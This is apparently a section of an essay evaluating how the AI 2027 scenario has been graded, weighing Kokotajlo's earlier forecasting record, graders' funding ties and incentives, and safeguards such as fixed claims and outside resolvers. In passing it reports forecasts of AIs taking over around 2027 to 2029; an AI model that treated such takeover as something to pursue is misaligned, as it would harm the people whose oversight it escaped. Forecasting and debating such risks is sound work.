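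Kokotajlo's 2021 essay can be compared with AI 2027 by how far ahead the predictions were made. AI 2027 predicts the Superhuman Coder 23 months after its publication. The essay's claims for 2023 were 17 to 28 months ahead, and half of them were fully right. AI 2027 predicts superintelligence after 32 months, about as far ahead as the essay's claims for 2024, of which 44% were fully right and 31% wrong. These success rates are probably too high for AI 2027's two central events because they include easy claims. Both events would score 4 or 5 for difficulty, the range in which Kokotajlo made all his clear errors.

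There is also no baseline, because nobody has graded another detailed story from 2021 in the same way. We therefore don't know how many of these claims an ordinary well-informed person would have got right. The State of AI Report scored 48% on full hits, or 57% with half credit for partial hits, against 54% and 67% for Kokotajlo. Its forecasts looked only a year ahead, which makes his result more impressive, but the report fixed its list of claims in advance, while a reader chose Kokotajlo's afterwards.

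Many of the 19 correct claims depend on one bet, that companies would keep building on large language models and that this would keep working. Those claims would have been right or wrong together. Kokotajlo deserves credit for making the bet in 2021, but the 19 claims count as far fewer than 19 independent pieces of evidence.

Readers also tend to hear about forecasters after they succeed, so a fair assessment of bold forecasters would have to include those who have been forgotten. If 100 equally skilled people had written such essays in 2021, luck alone would have made a few look remarkable. Those few would have found the largest audience for their next forecast, which would on average have been less accurate. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years". He also argued that "the sensible moderates keep getting wrecked" on AI, but acknowledged that some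 enthusiasts, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected AGI too early.

The record of the two earlier forecasts is a better guide to where errors are likely than to their direction. Graders found both Kokotajlo's 2021 essay and Aschenbrenner's forecasts more accurate on technology than on politics and society, and AI 2027's misses on Chinese nationalisation and public attention fit that pattern. But the 2021 essay was too cautious about AI's abilities, while AI 2027 has so far predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, so correcting it for Kokotajlo's earlier caution would have made it less accurate.

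The earlier record does not test predictions of an intelligence explosion. In a comment under *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo explained that his unfinished draft for 2027 had AIs taking over that year, with a singularity between about 2027 and 2029. He never published it because he found the takeover difficult to write. AI 2027 predicts much the same thing for nearly the same years, so the most important part of both forecasts will become testable at about the same time.

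## What each grader stood to gain

A good forecasting record can help someone get a job. About a year after Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, OpenAI hired him for its policy team, according to Astral Codex Ten. On its team page, the AI Futures Project still introduces him as having written a forecast that "held up well". Most people who have graded AI 2027 have less at stake, but nearly all of them had some reason to prefer one verdict to another.

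Some of these interests are documented, such as a grant, a job, a co-authored forecast or a public commitment. Others are guesses about motives. A documented interest doesn't show that anyone skewed a grade, but it indicates which verdict to expect. A verdict against that interest deserves some extra trust. This test fails for graders with interests on both sides, because any verdict goes against one of them.

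### One funder, several organisations

The AI Futures Project is a charity funded mostly by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor. In a fundraising appeal, the AI Futures Project (2025) reported $1.44 million from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors, about two-thirds of the total. It didn't name the private donors, so outsiders can't check whether they have a stake in how the forecasts are graded.

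Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives a larger figure for the same grant, $2,035,000. The two agree, because the larger one includes $95,000 in early grants and a $500,000 pledge to match other people's donations. The money in that round came from one person, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The same round recommended:

- $1,311,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong
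- $750,000 for Metaculus
- $548,000 for METR
- $170,000 for Sage Future, apparently the organisation that Lifland co-founded and still advises

With the AI Futures Project's grant, that comes to $4.8 million, or 14% of the round. Zvi Mowshowitz, who later commented on the authors' November update, was one of the twelve people who advised Tallinn on the grants. FutureSearch and Epoch AI don't appear in the published list.

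There is no sign that Tallinn wanted any particular verdict. METR's study, which found that AI slowed developers down, is even one reason the authors' uplift grade was so low. His funding more likely mattered through his choice of groups. A donor who worries about AI will tend to support groups that take short timelines seriously, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among groups without a shared donor.

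The table sets each grader's interests beside the verdict.

| Grader | Interest | Basis | Verdict it favours | Did the verdict go that way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's authors | Donors who back the team's judgement | Documented | Close to the scenario's pace | No, 65% in February |
| AI 2027's authors | Policy work that assumes AGI is coming | Documented | Late, but on the same path | Yes |
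| AI 2027's authors | A reputation for candour | Inferred | A strict grade | Yes |
| FutureSearch | Its own later forecast | Documented | Slow progress | Yes in October 2025, no in April 2026 |
| FutureSearch | Co-authorship of AI 2027 | Documented | Close parallels | No in October 2025, yes in April 2026 |
| Tracker's author | A wish to create urgency | Stated by the author | Risks on time or early | Yes |
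| Forum reviewers | Standing among readers who worry about AI | Inferred | Nearly on time | No in July 2025, yes in October 2025 |
| Second Thoughts | Doubts about an "explosive" view of AI | Stated in the review | Weaker progress than 65% suggests | Yes |
| Marcus | A long public case against near-term AGI | Documented | Failure | Yes |
| Metaculus | A grant from the authors' funder | Documented | None that is obvious | No verdict yet |
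| Epoch AI, AI Digest and AI Futures Project | AI Futures Project helped write the analysis | Documented | People with short timelines forecast well | Partly |

### Why a harsh self-grade need not be neutral

The authors had a financial reason to give themselves a good grade. They told donors in their funding appeal that a donation was "a bet on our team" rather than on any specific activity. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, gave a small sum and cited the team's "excellent track record", even though he thought the scenario was substantially too fast. Donors like him are paying for the authors' judgement, which a scorecard helps them assess.

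Lifland and Kokotajlo nevertheless chose 65% as their headline figure, though they could have used 75% or 84%, and they put uplift at only 17% of the predicted pace. In a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, one of them said the method had arguably graded the forecast "unfairly harshly". By the simple test, these grades went against their own interest and deserve extra trust.

But forecasters also gain from grading themselves strictly, because admitting their misses makes them more believable when they talk about 2028. The reader who would have put the forecast's accuracy at 75–80% called their grade of 65% "quite fair" and better calculated than his own. The tracker's author and Second Thoughts both quoted the 65% without accusing the forecasters of flattering themselves.

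The lower average also fitted the authors' other publications better. Sixteen days before the February grading, they had published medians of late 2029 (Kokotajlo's) and early 2032 for the Automated Coder. At a pace of 84%, the Superhuman Coder, a stronger milestone, would have arrived in July 2027, more than two years before the earlier median. At 65%, it would arrive in March 2028, closer to both medians. By August, Kokotajlo's median had moved to November 2027, and the grade rose to 75%.

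The grade and the medians therefore moved together both times. That could be because the authors responded to the same evidence in both, which would be proper, or because people prefer numbers that don't contradict what they have just published. Outsiders can't tell which, since the authors settled on the list of claims and the averaging method after they had seen the results.

The AI 2027 team's interest in the verdict "slower, but on track" matters most. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said that a scenario makes the subject feel "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument does. He was pleased that many readers had concluded that powerful AI could come quickly, which was roughly the team's intended message. In its appeal, the project said it planned exercises for senior officials in Washington, meetings with members of Congress and a policy "playbook". Larsen has since led *AI 2040: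 Plan A*, a scenario that sets out what the team thinks the US government should do. Lifland told AXRP that AGI would probably arrive in roughly 2030 in that scenario.

A grade of 65% suits the graders' policy work. It moves the forecast for superintelligence from December 2027 to May 2029, which is close enough to matter to a politician in office today. If the graders had concluded that AI was on a different path altogether, the case for that work would be much weaker.

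The pace method can't produce that conclusion, because any pace above zero gives a date. Even the uplift grade of 0.17x, the worst of the main results, would only move superintelligence to December 2040. In a footnote, Lifland and Kokotajlo mention that events may be "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they give no rule for recognising this. One possible rule is that the scenario's later chapters no longer count as a forecast if uplift hasn't reached a stated level by a stated date.

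I don't think this shows that the authors chose the method to protect their conclusion. A reader commenting on their blog recalled, in his own words, Kokotajlo telling him that the project wasn't really aimed at political change. The appeal to donors suggests otherwise, but wanting to influence policy is also a reason to want accurate forecasts.

### The authors' defence

The best defence of the February post is that it gives readers enough information to dispute its results. It links to a spreadsheet of all the quantitative predictions and how they resolved. It also gives the 75% and 84% averages next to the 65%, so a reader who rejects the category method can use the other numbers.

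They also admit mistakes in public, including the coding error in their launch graph and the omission that a reader found in the February post. Lifland told AXRP that Peter Johnson had found problems in the timelines model before titotal did. Johnson hadn't written a long post about it, so few people would have noticed if Lifland had left him out.

This is strong evidence that the authors didn't simply inflate their own grades. Anyone can check whether OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, so a false entry in the spreadsheet wouldn't last long. A public spreadsheet is a weaker check on judgment calls, such as which claims to drop in August, because readers can disagree with those but can't show that they are wrong. I therefore trust the authors' individual grades more than their averages, except the grade for uplift.

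### FutureSearch had two reasons to be right

AI 2027 was good publicity for the company FutureSearch. According to a profile published by the Lifeboat Foundation, Schwarz co-founded FutureSearch in August 2023, and it raised $5.79 million in December 2024, four months before the scenario came out. When the scenario launched, FutureSearch issued a press release about its part in the work, saying that Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, "contributed to the report". In early 2026, FutureSearch opened its research and forecasting platform to the public.

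The firm gains if its cautious forecast proves right or if the famous scenario it worked on proves accurate. In October 2025 Schwarz interpreted the evidence as favouring caution. In April 2026 the reviewer found many parallels between the scenario and real events, and moved the firm's forecast a year earlier.

The April review is partly an admission against interest, but the concession did FutureSearch little harm. Its median of 2031 was still later than Kokotajlo's mid-2028 and Lifland's mid-2030, so it remained the cautious member of the group. FutureSearch also opened the review with a chart that credits it with foresight, before reporting its own change of mind. According to the caption, the other forecasters "drifted toward FutureSearch's conservative position" during 2025 before they "snapped back".

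Neither interest explains why the reviewer judged that Mythos had not yet reached Agent-2's ability to survive on its own, since overstating the match would have made a more dramatic parallel.

### Graders with a case to make

The tracker's author openly says that people without a technical background kept dismissing AI 2027 in conversation, and that the author wanted a record to show them. The author also works on "AI transformation", which usually means helping organisations adopt AI. People who do that work have a commercial reason to want clients to believe that AI is moving fast, but nothing suggests that this affected the labels.

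The wish for urgency matters more, because the tracker's main thesis supports urgency at almost any speed of progress. By its reasoning, people should worry if AI is on schedule, because the scenario is coming true, and also if AI is late, because the risks have come first. The author's concession that most capability predictions were behind schedule therefore did not weaken the thesis.

The author's strictness elsewhere is better evidence of good faith. The author refused to accept METR's time horizons in place of the missing RE-Bench score, even though doing so would have made the scenario look closer to its schedule.

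The LessWrong reviewers have no known financial interest in AI 2027. They may have wanted approval from a readership that takes AI risk very seriously, though this is an inference. If that motive were strong, their verdicts should have leaned the same way, but the July review found progress at about half the scenario's speed and the October post found it weeks behind. Readers also criticized the October post as too generous, so praising the scenario wasn't an easy way to win their approval.

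The Second Thoughts reviewer preferred the view that AI's effects are "complicated" to the view that they will be explosive. AI 2027's authors pointed out three mistakes in the review, about uplift, revenue and AI propaganda, and all three made AI 2027 look worse. If each mistake were equally likely to help or hurt the scenario, all three would point the same way one time in four, so this is weak evidence of bias. The reviewer had also warned in Second Thoughts that the 80% revenue figure might be conservative, and it was.

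Marcus had the clearest stake. He had criticised AI 2027 when it came out, had a bet with Miles Brundage about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027, and had argued for years that AGI was not close. A verdict of "officially postponed" supported that position. He also complained that the podcast hosts he thought were influencing the White House had refused to let him reply to the scenario.

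His interest doesn't make the verdict wrong, because he relied on Kokotajlo's own revision, and a concession from the other side is good evidence whoever reports it. But it shows in what he left out, chiefly that Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when AI 2027 was published.

Marcus called documents like AI 2027 "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, because a belief that AGI is imminent helps those companies raise money. He may be right about the effect, but his charge is much less convincing as a claim about motive, since Kokotajlo left OpenAI in protest and in the scenario an AI company brings about human extinction. The charge also has no bearing on the grades, because a company can profit from a forecast whether or not it is accurate.

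### The joint survey analysis

The AI Futures Project helped write Epoch AI's analysis of the AI Digest survey, so the analysis is less of an outside check on the people around AI 2027 than it appears. Epoch AI's *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* lists Kokotajlo as a research adviser. It also lists Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, and Brundage, who made the bet with Marcus. Lifland gave feedback on the analysis, and in January 2026 he invited readers of the AI Futures Project blog to fill in the next survey.

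These ties create an incentive to conclude that people with short timelines forecast well, but respondents with longer timelines did slightly better. The group as a whole also overestimated public concern about AI. The analysis includes a warning that a good score on RE-Bench doesn't mean AI can automate research, which AI 2027's supporters might have preferred to omit.

Epoch AI's interpretation slightly favours the view that AI is important. It concluded that forecasters shouldn't change their views much because SWE-bench Verified fell short of expectations, yet took the revenue result as a hint that AI is "an even bigger deal than we thought". The benchmark score fell well short, rising 9.2 points from 71.7%, or 56% of the 16.3-point gain the median respondent expected. Revenue was a bigger surprise, so treating the two results differently is defensible, but a sceptic would probably have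 made more of the benchmark result and less of the revenue.

Graders would find it hard to skew the numbers. Respondents answered fixed questions before the results existed, AI Digest published the reasoning behind each resolution, and Epoch AI noted in the text that it had changed the OSWorld result.

### Self-grading with fixed rules

Self-grading can leave less room for choice than this. The State of AI Report (2026) also grades its own predictions, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses out of 69. That is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% if partial hits count as half. The report has an interest in grading itself and advertises the practice: "Most year-ahead commentary in AI is never checked. Ours is." But it gives each prediction a threshold and a deadline, never edits the wording afterwards, and publishes a justification for every verdict.

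They also keep a prediction as a miss if it comes true late. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. They graded that a miss in 2019, although chips were at the centre of US export controls by 2022. A 2023 prediction that somebody would spend over $1 billion on training one model also came true late and stayed a miss. If they had counted both as hits once they came true, as the AI 2027 Tracker might have, the strict score would be 51%.

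Partial hits still leave room for discretion. Eight of the first 59 forecasts were partial hits, compared with five of the ten from 2025. If forecasts were as likely to be partial hits in 2025 as before, the chance of five or more in ten would be less than 1%. The 2025 score is 20% with no credit for partial hits, 45% with half credit, and would be 70% with full credit.

The change doesn't prove that the graders became more generous. They may have written more demanding predictions, or marked down forecasts they would once have called hits. They advise readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion", and readers can look up the five justifications.

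### Safeguards to look for

Anyone who grades AI 2027 probably cares about the result, so it is more useful to ask what would have stopped a grader from getting the answer they wanted.

Fixing the claims in advance stops a grader from picking the ones that did well. Open data lets someone else redo the calculation. If a grader states what would change a grade, readers can see later whether the standard moved. With an outside resolver, someone other than the forecaster settles the ambiguous cases. Visible corrections show whether a grader responds to unwelcome evidence.

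In the table, "partly" under open data means readers can look up the quoted passages and events, but the grader published no dataset. A dash means no correction is known.

| Scorecard | Claims fixed in advance | Open data | Conditions for changing a grade | Outside resolver | Visible corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026 | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AI 2027 Tracker | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
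| LessWrong check, October 2025 | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| FutureSearch, April 2026 | No | Partly | No | No | – |
| Second Thoughts | No | Borrowed from the authors | No | No | Yes |
| Marcus | One claim | No | No | No | – |
| Metaculus series | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Epoch AI, AI Digest and AI Futures Project | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| State of AI Report | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
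| *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* | No | Partly | Promised for all eight claims, spelled out in the post for four | No | – |

The authors and the tracker get "partly" for fixed claims because AI 2027's wording was public in April 2025, but they chose afterwards which sentences to grade. Marcus gets credit for one claim because in 2025 he had named AI that is "great" at helping with AI research as the thing to watch. The survey gets "partly" for its resolver because its organisers, including the AI Futures Project, graded other people's forecasts rather than their own.

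Metaculus has every safeguard but hasn't yet produced a verdict on the scenario. The scorecards people quote have fewer safeguards, and nearly all of them lack an outside resolver. An outside resolver would have helped most with the claims that graders still dispute, such as whether Mythos corresponds to Agent-1 or Agent-2.

The authors have one more chance to add safeguards before the figures for the end of 2026 come in. In February they named the measures they would follow but not how much each would count. They could publish the weights in December and ask someone else to settle unclear cases. A critic such as titotal would be more persuasive than Metaculus, which shares a funder with them, or Epoch AI, which Kokotajlo advises.
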